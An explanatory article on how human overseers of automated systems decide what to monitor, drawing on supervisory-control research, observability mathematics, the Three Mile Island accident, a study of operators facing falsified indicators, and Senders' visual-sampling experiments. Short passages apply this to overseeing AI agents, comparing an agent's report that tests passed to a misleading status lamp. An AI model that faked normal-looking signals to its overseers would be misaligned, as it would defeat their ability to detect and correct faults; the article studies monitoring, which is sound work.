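# How human overseers choose what to monitor in complex automated systems with limited visibility

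## What an overseer can see and what looking costs

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed, without operating it moment by moment. Pilots do this while the autopilot flies, as do control room operators in power stations, waterworks and chemical plants and, more recently, people who hand tasks to AI agents. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy used the term for initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

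An overseer is the person responsible for a complex automated system. Overseers usually have limited visibility, because instruments show only part of what the system is doing and nobody can watch them all at once. Choosing what to monitor is therefore a large part of the job. Researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have been trying to describe and improve that choice since at least the 1960s.

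### How supervising differs from operating by hand

Someone who operates a machine by hand reads a gauge, turns a valve and reads the gauge again. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) depicts supervisory control as two such loops. In the lower loop, a computer reads the instruments and moves the valves. In the upper loop, a person gives the computer its goals and gets reports back. The person has six jobs: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, noticing when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists fault diagnosis as a separate job.

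Manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they control because they have to look at them to do the work. An overseer has no such reason to look at anything in particular. *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) describes normal supervision as essentially a search task. The overseer knows what value each variable should have and how far it may stray, and scans the instruments for one that has strayed too far. The overseer takes hardly any control action until something goes wrong, and then has to become an active controller again. Moray also mentions operators who preferred older, less automatic plants with worse displays. They felt they were controlling the process on the old equipment, but only moving the pointers on the instruments on the new.

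*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why overseeing automation is harder than it looks. Designers who think people are unreliable automate what they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. Both tasks need knowledge and skill that people build up by running the process, which the automation now does. It is also odd to ask a person to check that the computer is doing the job well, when the company installed it because it does the job better than a person.

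Restating Bainbridge's case, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues against giving the monitoring to an unskilled person who calls for help when needed, because that person would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed reported cases and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. A collection of published cases cannot show how common they are, however.

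### A plant with four variables

An invented plant, in which a tank warms water for a factory, helps to define the terms. Water enters at 20 °C, passes over a steam-filled coil, and should leave at 60 °C. One automatic controller keeps the tank half full. Another holds the temperature at 60 °C by opening or closing the steam valve. Over the weeks, mineral scale builds up on the coil and blocks some of the heat.

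| Variable | Has a sensor? | On the screen at the start of a shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Water level | Yes | Yes |
| Water temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Opening of the steam valve | Yes | No, the overseer has to call it up |
| Scale on the coil | No | No |

The screen has room for two readings, so calling up the valve opening pushes the level or the temperature off it.

The *state* of a system is the values of all the variables that determine how it will behave next, which here are all four rows of the table. A *signal* is anything the overseer can inspect that carries information about the state, such as a gauge, a log or a test result. A *hidden variable* is a part of the state that no available signal shows directly, such as the scale in this plant. *Information search* means using time, attention or actions to learn about the system. A *control input* is an action meant to change the system's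 state. The overseer of the tank can set a new target temperature, work the steam valve by hand, or shut the plant down to clean the coil. Some actions serve both purposes, as when somebody nudges a valve partly to see what happens.

A little arithmetic shows why the scale matters. Count heat in units that each warm the passing water by one degree, so that the plant needs 40 units to get from 20 °C to 60 °C. A clean coil with the valve fully open delivers 100 units. If scale blocks a share *s* of the heat, the controller has to open the valve to

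valve opening = 40% ÷ (1 − *s*)

Suppose the scale blocks one more percentage point every day. The valve is 40% open on the day after a cleaning, 50% on day 20, 80% on day 50 and 100% on day 60. The thermometer reads 60 °C throughout. After day 60 the controller cannot open the valve any further, and the water starts to cool. By day 70 the coil delivers 30 units and the water leaves at 50 °C.

Bainbridge warned of this kind of case when she wrote that automatic control can camouflage a failure. The controller counteracts changes in the variable, so no trend appears until it is beyond control. Temperature is the variable the factory's staff care about, but for sixty days it tells them less about the coming fault than any other reading in the plant.

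### Three limits on what the overseer sees

Sheridan uses control engineering notation, with *X* for the true state variables, *Y* for the measured ones and *U* for the control inputs. *Y* is usually smaller than *X* and noisier. A human overseer sees even less, because only some of *Y* is displayed at a given moment and the overseer looks at only part of the display. The tank's state has four variables, of which three have sensors, two are on the screen, and the overseer is reading one.

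**No sensor** measures the scale on the coil, so nothing the overseer does at the console will display it. The overseer needs either a new instrument or an inference from the existing ones. Control engineers automate such inferences with an estimator, or observer, which Sheridan defines as a computer model that engineers match to the process on some variables so that it can estimate others that are hard to measure. In the tank, the overseer can make the inference with the formula above. If the inflow is still at 20 °C, a valve at 80% means that scale is blocking half the heat.

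Public water supply is a serious case of this limit. Su and Yurcik (2005), in *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks*, reported that operators of water systems typically saw only pressure in real time, which reveals a burst main, and sometimes residual chlorine. No rule required real-time monitoring for contamination, and plants had no tools for it. The instruments may well have improved in the two decades since, but the trade-off they described is general. Each extra monitoring station adds less to the chance of detecting contamination than the one before, and past a certain number, new stations mostly duplicate existing readings and give the operator more to read.

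Sometimes a system measures something but does not show it on the screen. The computer always has the reading for how far the steam valve is open, so another sensor would not help. The designer has to change what the screen shows or make the missing reading quicker to call up. Su and Yurcik found this problem in the control rooms of electric power grids, which did not have enough display area for everything. A map board gave an overview with few or no numbers, and the details were on separate displays for individual substations. The arrangement of the data also matters. Many grid displays grouped readings by equipment location, which helps an operator see how neighbouring parts relate, but a single task could then require readings from all over the system.

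Screens that show information on request ease the shortage of display space, but Moray pointed out that the overseer then has to act in order to see, and can make mistakes in doing so. He gave the example of a widely used keyboard on which a resting wrist could press the "no scroll" key and freeze the screen without any sign. An overseer who did this would go on reading out-of-date readings from the plant.

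An overseer can miss information that is on display because they are looking at something else. The level gauge can show that a tank is filling while the overseer reads the thermometer. Moray worked on the assumption that a person scanning a large panel takes in one source at a time, since sharp vision covers only a small part of the visual field and the edge of vision picks up little except movement. He imagined a console about 120 degrees wide and noted that a large power station may have thousands of displays and controls. He judged that laboratory results suggesting people can take in several things at once depended on special conditions and did not apply where the eyes have to move.

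Overseers can distribute their attention better if they check displays in a sensible order and at a sensible frequency, or if an alarm directs them to the right place. Looking at a gauge is not always enough, though. Bainbridge remarks that plants used to make operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Telling the limits apart matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Watching the thermometer more closely will not reveal the scale in the tank. A scale sensor would, but it would add a fourth reading to a screen that has room for two. A bigger screen could show all four, but the overseer would then have more to look at. After an accident, an investigator who concludes only that "the overseer did not see it" cannot know whether to recommend a sensor, a new display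 or a different routine, because any of the three limits could be the reason.

### Inspecting, acting or leaving alone

At any moment the overseer can inspect a signal, make a control input, or leave the system alone. Leaving it alone is usually right, since the automation handles most of what happens, but the overseer has to know when it is. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares the automation to a talented assistant and notes that the person must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether the assistant needs help. A decision to do nothing therefore also depends on an estimate, which the overseer sometimes made long ago.

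**Inspecting** takes time, during which the overseer can't see whatever they would otherwise be looking at. Suppose a stuck inlet valve would take the tank from half full to overflowing in ten minutes. Viewing the valve opening instead of the level for twenty seconds then risks very little, but forgetting to switch back risks a flood. Inspecting the variable with no sensor is far more disruptive, because somebody has to shut the plant, drain the tank and look at the coil, which might stop production for six hours.

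Looking also burdens memory. A reading starts to go out of date as soon as the overseer looks away, and a diagnosis often requires several readings together. Moray put the span of immediate memory at about seven items, and at no more than about three when new values keep replacing old ones. Because each look adds a burden, the overseer has to judge the best interval between looks instead of checking everything continually.

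Acting can itself be a mistake. A valve position of 50% could result from twenty days of scale on the coil. It could also occur with a clean coil if the inflow had cooled to 10 °C, because the plant would then need 50 units of heat. An overseer who orders a cleaning based on that reading alone may lose six hours only to find that the coil was already clean.

A subtler drawback of taking over by hand is that it can obscure the signals the overseer needs for the next decision. The water responds to the steam valve only after a delay. A practised operator allows for that, but someone who has spent a year watching the automation may open the valve, see no change, open it further and overshoot. Bainbridge describes how such an operator can set the process oscillating, and then cannot easily tell whether the instruments are showing a fault in the plant or the effects of their own bad correction.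 The corrections also add to the workload at the worst time.

An overseer also needs time to form a working picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An overseer called to a sudden fault has to make decisions knowing much less about what the process is doing.

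**Leaving alone** does no visible harm on the day. On day 50 the tank is delivering water at exactly 60 °C, and the overseer has ten days to schedule a cleaning at a convenient hour. On day 59 the reading on the screen has not changed, but only one day is left. The margin also shrinks faster towards the end. Scale uses up ten points of valve opening in the first twenty days and twenty points in the last ten.

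How long an overseer can wait depends on how quickly the fault develops. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown could work when the process can run for several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she argued that the response must be automatic, and that if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

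Each option affects the others. A twenty-second check can prevent a needless shutdown, and leaving the system alone for a week can turn a minor decision into an urgent one. The tank is simple enough to work out on paper, but real plants are more complex, and people can have serious difficulty even with a laboratory system of 15 variables.

Someone supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself, has the same three options: open a file or log to see what the agent did, interrupt or correct it, or let it run. Reading everything would use up the time that delegation was meant to save. A needless interruption can spoil work that was going well, and later steps may build on an unnoticed mistake. The agent leaves records of its steps and often of its written reasoning, but like the tank readings, these show only part of what determines what it will do next.

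## Choosing signals that reveal the hidden state

The overseer of the warming tank can infer the hidden scale from the steam valve's opening, but not from the thermometer. Anyone choosing what to monitor therefore needs to know whether the chosen signals, taken together and over time, determine the variables that no sensor measures. If they do, control engineers call the system *observable*, and for simple systems a short calculation shows whether it is.

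### A test for whether the signals suffice

Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, describe a system with two equations, one for how the state changes and one for how the measured variables depend on the state. For a linear system that moves in steps and receives no control input, the equations are

x(k+1) = A x(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here x(k) is the list of state variables at step k, and y(k) is the list of readings. The matrix A describes how each state variable affects itself and the others one step later, and C describes how each state variable affects each reading. The system is observable if a finite run of readings is enough to determine the starting state. Anyone who knows A can then calculate every later state, including the present one.

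For example, the state of a trolley rolling along a straight track at constant velocity has two variables, position and velocity. If the only sensor measures position and reads 3 m, then 5 m one second later, an operator can work out both variables: the trolley started at 3 m and moves at 2 m/s. If the only sensor measures velocity, every reading is 2 m/s whether the trolley started at 3 m or 300 m, so the operator can't determine its position.

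The rank test checks this numerically. The new position is the old position plus the velocity, and the velocity stays the same, so the rows of A are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first reading equals C times the starting state and the second equals CA times the starting state, so each gives one equation in the two unknowns. The *rank* is the number of independent equations, and the system is observable if the rank equals the number of state variables.

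| Sensor | C | CA | Rank | What the readings reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | Position and velocity |
| Velocity | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | Velocity only |

With the velocity sensor, the second equation and every later one repeat the first. In general, this test needs at most n steps of readings for a system with n state variables. Further steps never raise the rank, so if a sensor fails the test after n steps, more readings won't help.

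Sometimes a sensor reveals a variable very different from the one it measures. Liu and Barabási describe a rocket whose state consists of altitude, velocity and mass, with altitude as the only measurement. The test gives a rank of 3 for their linearised equations as long as the engine is burning. Successive altitudes give the velocity, and changes in velocity give the acceleration. Under a known thrust, a lighter rocket accelerates faster, so the record of altitudes also gives the mass.

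The warming tank shows the opposite problem if the overseer does not know how cold the inflow is. When the coil is nearly clean, each degree of colder inflow opens the steam valve by one percentage point, and each percentage point of scale opens it by about 0.4. Inflow temperature and scale change little within an hour, so every valve reading in that time gives the same row, (1, 0.4), and the rank is 1 for two unknowns. A thermometer in the inlet pipe adds the row (1, 0) and raises the rank to 2. The overseer can then calculate the scale from the two readings, even though the thermometer does not respond to scale.

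Somebody has to know A for any of this to work. Liu and Barabási point out that using such equations requires an accurate wiring diagram, a description of how the parts interact, and precise parameters, and that most complex systems lack at least one of these. For example, engineers may have the wiring diagram of a communication network but not the equations for what happens on it. An overseer who uses the wrong equations can draw a false conclusion even if the gauge is accurate.

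### Noise and missing variables

The rank test also assumes perfect readings, but real gauges have random errors. If a reading of the steam valve is typically off by two percentage points, averaging N independent readings divides that error by the square root of N, so a hundred readings reduce it to 0.2 percentage points. Averaging helps less if the readings are so close together that the same disturbance affects several of them. Spacing readings out can also improve estimates of velocity. If each position reading for the trolley may be off by up to a metre, the velocity calculated from two readings may be off by up to 2 m/s when they are one second apart, but only 0.2 m/s when they are ten seconds apart.

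Taking more readings of one variable does not make up for failing to measure another. If a tank's inlet pipe has no thermometer, an overseer who sees a valve at 50% cannot tell whether scale or a cold inflow is the cause. Even a thousand readings of the valve would only establish its position more precisely.

Ghoroghi, Rezgui and Ghaemi (2026) prove a general version of this in *Equilibrium decisions under partial observation*. They had in mind cities that record only some traffic indicators and want to know whether the transport network has improved by more than a set amount. A model built on the available indicators can settle on a precise answer that differs from the one a fuller model would give. They call this gap model bias and distinguish it from measurement noise. They then add up the possible sources of bias into an error budget, B, the most the missing variables could shift the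 answer in either direction.

Their central result is that nobody can reliably detect a true effect of size 2B or smaller from these signals, however many readings they take. If the true effect has size E and the missing variables shift the estimate down by E/2, the readings centre on E/2. If there is no effect and the missing variables shift the estimate up by E/2, the readings also centre on E/2. Both shifts are possible whenever E is at most 2B. The two situations then produce exactly the same pattern of readings, so in the worst case no test can detect the effect more often than it raises a false alarm.

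Detecting an effect only slightly larger than 2B takes a lot of data. In one of the paper's examples, the effect is 0.10 and the aim is to detect it at least 80% of the time. With an error budget (B) of 0.002, this takes about 671 units of statistical information, which grows in proportion to the number of independent readings. With a budget of 0.04 it takes about 15,000, and at 0.05 no amount would be enough. A standard test that ignored the bias raised false alarms up to 30% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

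The limit of 2B is a worst case, and someone who knows the direction or strength of the missing variable's effect can do better. The examples are small simulated systems, so they illustrate the mathematics but do not show how large the bias is in any real city or plant. The proof does not depend on the simulations, though, and it gives an overseer a reason to ask what is missing before asking for more frequent readings.

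Another of their simulations shows that an incident may not be over when the readings return to normal. A disturbance hits a system in which some variables recover quickly and others slowly, and the monitor covers only quick ones. The monitored variables recover in 5.8 days, but the whole system takes between 5.8 and 40 days, depending on how much of the disturbance fell on unmonitored variables. When the entire disturbance falls on unmonitored variables, full recovery takes 46 days and the monitor registers no disturbance.

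If the remedy is another sensor, choosing the sensors that are best individually can give a poor set. In an example from Ghoroghi and colleagues, the budget allows two of three sensors, and only the first two respond to the quantity of interest. Choosing the most informative sensor and then the best addition to it gives the first two, with a combined information score of 1.81. The second and third together score 40.7, because they pick up almost the same noise and subtracting one from the other leaves a much cleaner signal. The inlet thermometer in the tank is useful in a similar way.

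### Three Mile Island

In 1979, operators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania relied on two signals that did not show what they appeared to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates U.S. nuclear plants, describes the accident in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

At about four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the primary system, the circuit of water that cools the reactor core. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls this pressure, opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed once the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out as steam.

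The control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, but the President's Commission that investigated the accident under John Kemeny found that the indicator lamp showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether it had closed. The plant had installed the lamp after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The lamp therefore monitored the right valve but still contributed to the confusion.

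The operators also had no instrument that showed how much water covered the core, according to an older NRC account of the accident. The backgrounder explains that the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so a gauge seemed unnecessary. The staff relied on the water level in the pressurizer and assumed that the core was covered as long as that level was high enough.

Acting on that assumption, the staff turned off the reactor coolant pumps when the loss of pressure made them vibrate. They also cut back the flow of emergency cooling water because it might fill the pressurizer completely, which operators are supposed to avoid. Water no longer covered the core, which overheated and partly melted. According to the NRC, the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

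The pressurizer level was a *proxy*, a signal that stands in for a variable nobody measures, in this case the amount of water over the core. It was reliable while the rest of the circuit was full of liquid water. Once water boils elsewhere in the circuit, steam can push water up into the pressurizer and keep the level there high while the core runs dry. The leak therefore endangered the core and also made the proxy unreliable when the operators needed it.

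Training might have helped the operators see this. The President's Commission found that they had never had specific training in the dangers of saturation, when the water in the core is at its boiling point. Yet the company running the plant believed saturation had occurred in the incident a year before. Alarms were ringing throughout, and people under pressure tend to look at fewer things, but looking harder at the lamp and the pressurizer gauge would only have reinforced the operators' mistake.

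### What to ask about a signal

The lamp suggests asking whether a signal shows the thing itself or only a command to it. The same ambiguity could arise in the tank. If the screen shows the valve opening that the controller has requested, and the valve jams at 50% while the controller requests 80%, the overseer will calculate that scale is blocking half the heat and may order a cleaning that the coil does not need. A position sensor on the valve would prevent this. With an AI agent, a message announcing that the tests have passed resembles the lamp, and the output of the tests is closer to a position sensor. (How far to trust an agent's written reasoning is a harder matter.)

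An overseer should also know whether a signal can fail while looking normal. In a tank that always stays at 60 °C, a thermometer stuck at 60 °C looks the same as a working one. This failure is hardest to notice in readings that are supposed to stay constant, which are most of the readings in a well-automated plant. One remedy is to change something on purpose and see whether the reading changes too. Raising the target temperature by two degrees for a few minutes would reveal the stuck thermometer at very little risk. A proxy like the pressurizer level can mislead even when its gauge works perfectly, so the overseer also has to ask what must be true elsewhere in the system for the proxy to hold, and whether the fault they fear would change it.

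Neither precaution is as good as a second signal that does not depend on the first. Two displays fed by one sensor will agree even when the sensor is wrong. At Three Mile Island, a thermometer in the pipe downstream of the relief valve could serve as an independent check on the lamp, because steam escaping through an open valve heats the pipe whatever command the valve was sent. The falling pressure in the primary system was another independent clue, since an open valve would explain it.

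Two sensors are much less likely to give the same false reading at once if their failures are independent. Suppose each wrongly reads normal 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will wrongly read normal at once only one time in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures come from something they share, such as a power supply, this will happen about one time in 900. Adding a third sensor on the same supply would barely improve those odds, but moving one of the first two to a separate supply would help a good deal.

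When two signals disagree, the overseer knows that something is wrong but not which signal to believe. Sometimes they can use a third signal to decide. Otherwise they need a response that is safe whichever signal is right.

### Operators facing falsified indicators

Sabotage is harder to handle than accidental failure because an attacker can choose which signals to falsify and make several of them agree. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, cite the Stuxnet worm, which in 2010 took control of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility and made the control room displays show normal operation. They ran a pilot study of how licensed operators respond to false indicators.

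Two operators worked as a crew in a full-scale simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory. The supervisor chose the written procedures and called out the steps, and the other operator checked the plant and carried them out. The crew faced two faults that both drained cooling water from the reactor. In one, two valves opened and let high-pressure coolant into pipes not rated for it. In the other, modelled on Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open. The crew faced each fault once with accurate indicators and twice with indicators that falsely showed normal conditions. Other malfunctions came in between so that the operators would not learn to expect these two.

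The core had enough cooling in every run, and operators' ratings of their workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false indicators. For the fault with the two valves, they rated the run with true indicators as harder. Adams and colleagues had expected false indicators to make the plant less safe, the work harder and the operators less satisfied with their performance.

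These null results are very weak evidence that false indicators do no harm. With a single crew of two, only a very large difference could have reached significance. The runs with true indicators also came first, when the operators were still searching for the right panels, which probably explains the odd workload ratings. A real crew would have had at least three people, alarms that sounded from the relevant board, and colleagues out in the plant to ask. The plant's automatic safety systems also activated during the runs, so the cooling was not entirely due to the operators.

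The two operators' comments afterwards are more useful, though they come from only two people. They had noticed that some indicators did not respond correctly to their control actions, and they joked that one run could be a cyber-attack. A display that imitates normal operation is easiest to believe when nobody is adjusting the controls. Once an operator acts, the false reading has to change in the right direction, by the right amount and at the right time. To fake this correctly, an attacker needs a working model of the plant.

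The operators spent the first day trying to diagnose what was wrong with the plant. They then went back to what they said they would do at work, which was to follow the procedures, make the plant safe, and leave the diagnosis until it was stable.

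## Deciding how often to check each signal

An overseer needs to check each signal often enough to catch a fault before it does damage, but not so often that no time is left for the other signals. In the 1950s the psychologist John Senders proposed that the right rate depends on how fast a signal changes, and that designers could calculate that rate before they built a control panel.

### Two looks per cycle

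The *bandwidth* of a signal, W, is the highest frequency at which it changes appreciably, in cycles per second. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) restated the proposal that observers need to look 2W times a second at a signal of bandwidth W. This rate comes from the sampling theorem, which Claude Shannon had applied to communication channels. If a signal contains no frequencies above W, its values taken every 1/(2W) seconds are enough to reconstruct the whole curve.

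Suppose a pointer swings up and down once every ten seconds. Its bandwidth is 0.1 cycles per second, so an overseer needs to look at it 0.2 times a second, or once every five seconds. An overseer who looks every ten seconds finds the pointer in the same place each time and concludes that it is still. To one who looks every nine seconds, the pointer seems to drift through a cycle lasting a minute and a half. By the same arithmetic, a reservoir level whose fastest swings take twelve hours needs to be checked every six hours.

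Senders wanted to use the rule to calculate workload. From earlier experiments with aircraft instruments, he estimated that a look takes about 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement. A person can therefore make at most 2.5 looks a second, so the bandwidths on a panel can total no more than 1.25 hertz. A designer who wanted to add a dial could check whether the new total was still below that limit.

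The theorem applies to someone who wants to redraw the curve, but most overseers only want to know whether a reading is within its limits. Senders and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that overseers should still check signals in proportion to their bandwidth if all the signals vary by the same amount and have limits equally far from their averages, because a signal that moves twice as fast can then reach its limit in half the time. If the signals vary by different amounts or have limits at different distances, bandwidth alone gives the wrong proportions.

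### The dial experiments

Senders first tested the idea in the mid-1950s with five people and four dials, whose bandwidths ranged from 0.08 to 0.64 cycles per second. After practice, the participants looked at a dial about 2.4 more times per second for each extra cycle per second of bandwidth, slightly more than the rule predicts.

A later experiment with six meters gave a less clear result. Five high school students each watched two rows of three electrical meters and pressed a silent switch whenever a pointer went beyond 40 on a scale from −50 to +50. The bandwidths added up to 1.20, so the rule required 2.4 looks a second, nearly as many as Senders thought a person could make. After the students had practiced for about ten hours, the researchers filmed each student's eyes for about ten minutes at twelve frames a second to work out which meter the student was looking at.

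A camera fault and a dead dial spoiled two of the five recordings. The other three gave these averages, in looks per second:

| Bandwidth | Required (2W) | Counted on film | Corrected for repeat looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

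The students looked at faster dials more often, but not nearly in proportion to their bandwidth. The fastest dial had 16 times the bandwidth of the slowest, but on film the students looked at it only 2.3 times as often.

The last column corrects for looks that the camera could not separate. When a student reads the same dial twice in a row, their eyes do not move, so the film shows one long look instead of two. To estimate how many looks they had missed, the researchers assumed that a student picks each next dial at random, with chances proportional to bandwidth. On that assumption, 40% of looks at the fastest dial are followed by another look at it, so the 0.49 looks on film are 60% of the estimated total of 0.82.

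A straight line through the corrected figures is

f = 1.34W + 0.17

where f is the number of looks per second. Course slides from TU Delft print this line without giving its origin. It matches the results of this experiment, although the original graph has 1.69 instead of 0.169 because of a misplaced decimal point.

At a bandwidth of 0.05, the line gives 0.24 looks a second but the rule requires only 0.10, so the students were looking about every four seconds when every ten would have been enough. At a bandwidth of 0.5, slightly faster than the fastest dial, the line gives 0.84 looks a second and the rule requires 1.0. The line changes from too many looks to too few at a bandwidth of about 0.26.

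The finding that people check slow signals more often than the rule requires is well established, because the correction hardly affects it. How far they fall short on fast signals is much less certain. A line through the uncorrected figures is about 0.64W + 0.21, or 0.53 looks a second at a bandwidth of 0.5, which is barely half of what the rule requires. The correction also takes its proportions from the theory being tested, which makes the results agree with the theory more closely than they otherwise would.

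One student's fastest dial had stopped moving before the filming started. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and 9 times in the third, and by the tenth minute she had stopped looking at it. She spread the spare looks fairly evenly over the other five dials. This made sense if the dial was going to stay still, but she would have been slow to notice if it had started moving again.

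### Tracking the eyes and the pointers together

Senders did not record where the pointers were when a student looked at them, so he could not tell whether the positions affected when students looked. More than fifty years later, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated the six-dial experiment, with the same six bandwidths, in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018). They showed 86 university students seven 90-second videos of the dials and had them press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. An eye tracker recorded the students' gaze 2,000 times a second, synchronized with the pointer positions.

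The results were very close to the original ones. Senders' 1983 doctoral thesis gives the line 0.61W + 0.18 for his six-dial experiments. The new students' line was 0.61W + 0.21 for the first video they watched and 0.68W + 0.19 for the last. Eisma and colleagues did not correct for repeat looks, so their study supports the shallower line fitted to the counted looks but does not test the steeper 1.34W line.

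The synchronised recordings showed that the students did not check each dial at regular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers. When the pointer on a low-bandwidth dial moved at 40 degrees a second, they looked at it about as much as at one on a high-bandwidth dial moving at that speed.

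Senders believed that people needed long practice to learn the bandwidth of each signal. The new students practised for only 20 seconds, with a single dial, yet produced nearly the same line. Eisma and colleagues concluded that people respond mostly to what the pointers are doing at the time, which they can partly see in their peripheral vision. If that is right, the line holds for visible, moving pointers and may not apply to readings that an overseer has to call up on a screen.

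The arrangement of the dials also affected how often people looked at them. Looks per second rose by 1.00 for each extra cycle per second of bandwidth when the fastest dials were in the middle of the panel, but by only 0.44 when the fast dials were towards the corners. A single formula for checking rates can therefore be wrong by a factor of two because of the layout alone.

The students caught only about half of the threshold crossings, even though a key press within half a second of a crossing counted as a catch. They did worst on the slowest dial, catching 31% of crossings despite looking at it roughly three times as often as the 2W rule requires. The 2W rule gives the rate needed to redraw a signal's curve afterwards, but catching the moment a pointer crosses a line may require more frequent looks.

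### Why slow signals get too many looks

Forgetting is one likely reason the students looked at slow dials more often than the 2W rule predicts. Under the rule, they should have looked at the slowest dial about once every 17 seconds. By then they would have read some 40 other values and might have forgotten the last reading. Senders and colleagues argued that uncertainty about a signal grows both because the pointer moves and because the memory of it fades. For a slow dial, the fading may matter more. The students were already working near their limit, so extra looks at slow dials left fewer for the fast ones.

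Forgetting could also help explain why the four-dial experiment fitted the rule much better. The total bandwidth was 1.20 in both experiments, but the six-dial panel included two very slow dials, which gave the students more to remember.

People can see how fast a pointer is moving as well as where it is. An extension of the sampling theorem shows that someone who gets both position and speed from each look needs only half as many looks, or W a second. At that rate, the fastest dial needed 0.48 looks a second, and the students gave it 0.49 by the uncorrected count. They may therefore have neglected fast signals less than it appeared. A slow pointer may move too little during a brief look for anyone to see its speed, so the reduction in looks would be smaller for slow dials.

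The signals in the experiment were also too predictable. Senders and colleagues had made them by adding sine waves, and noticed that the pointers swung rather like pendulums. When they used filtered random noise instead, the students complained that the task was much harder. The time they spent looking away from the dials fell from about 5% to 0.5%, and their checking rates moved closer to the 2W rule, although they still looked at the slow dials too often. This directly supports the explanation, but it comes from only two students. Eisma and colleagues also built their signals from sine waves, so their replication has the same weakness.

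Donk and Hagemeister (1994), in *Visual instrument monitoring as affected by simultaneous self-paced card sorting*, linked the pattern to a difference in how participants timed their checks. Participants tended to check fast signals at regular intervals but to use the last reading of a slow signal to decide when to look again. If so, a single line fitted to all the dials combines two kinds of behaviour.

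These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. They also share the assumption that 2W is the correct rate, which may be wrong when each check takes a lot of time or effort.

### Weighing the cost of a look

Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) treats the interval between looks as an economic decision. The overseer resets the controls after each look, using the best information available, and wants the interval with the highest overall payoff. Sheridan used preposterior analysis, which estimates what information is worth before anyone has it. The overseer works out how much better they could act if they knew each possible reading, then averages these gains, weighted by how likely each reading is. A look is worthwhile if the average gain exceeds its cost.

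A simple case shows how this works. Suppose each look costs c. Just after a look, the overseer has the system as it should be and expects no loss. As time passes, the expected loss per minute grows steadily, by r for each minute since the last look. It is therefore rt after t minutes. Over a whole interval of T minutes it averages half its final value, which is rT/2. The overseer pays for one look per interval, or c/T per minute, so the average cost per minute is

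c/T + rT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/T² + r/2 = 0, so T = √(2c/r)

If a look costs £2 and r is £0.04, the best interval is √(4/0.04), or 10 minutes.

| Interval | Looks, per minute | Expected loss, per minute | Total, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | £0.40 | £0.10 | £0.50 |
| 10 minutes | £0.20 | £0.20 | £0.40 |
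| 20 minutes | £0.10 | £0.40 | £0.50 |

An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the cost by only a quarter. Because the best interval depends on the square root of r, an overseer who misjudges r by a factor of four will set an interval that is off by only a factor of two. This tolerance is useful because c and r are often guesses in a real plant.

Now suppose the loss from a second signal grows 25 times as fast, so r is £1. The best interval is √(4/1), or 2 minutes. This means checking the second signal 5 times as often as the first, because 5 is the square root of 25. Checks and losses together then cost £2 a minute. Checking it 25 times as often as the first, or every 24 seconds, would raise the total to £5.20 a minute, as would checking it every 10 minutes, like the first signal.

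The same ratio holds if the overseer has a fixed number of looks to share out and nobody charges for them. The cost of looking at one signal is then the extra loss on the others while the overseer is not watching them. Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, tested a model of this kind on pilots in a flight simulator. In the model, the risk attached to each instrument grows until the pilot looks at it, and the instruments compete for the next look. (How overseers choose between competing signals is a larger question, which also involves expectancy and value.)

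If the loss grows in proportion to bandwidth, the square-root rule implies that a dial with 16 times the bandwidth should get 4 times the looks. The 2W rule requires 16 times as many. In the six-dial experiment, the students gave it 3.7 times as many by the corrected figures and 2.3 times as many by the uncorrected ones. The match between 3.7 and 4 may be a coincidence, since nobody measured how the expected loss grew in that experiment, and the predicted ratio would be different if the loss did not grow in proportion to bandwidth. Still, an overseer who spreads looks more evenly than the 2W rule requires is not necessarily making a mistake.

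However, people do not necessarily choose the best interval. The experiment in *Supervisory sampling and control* charged participants for each look and for the squared error of their predictions. Their choices differed from the best possible strategy in several consistent ways.

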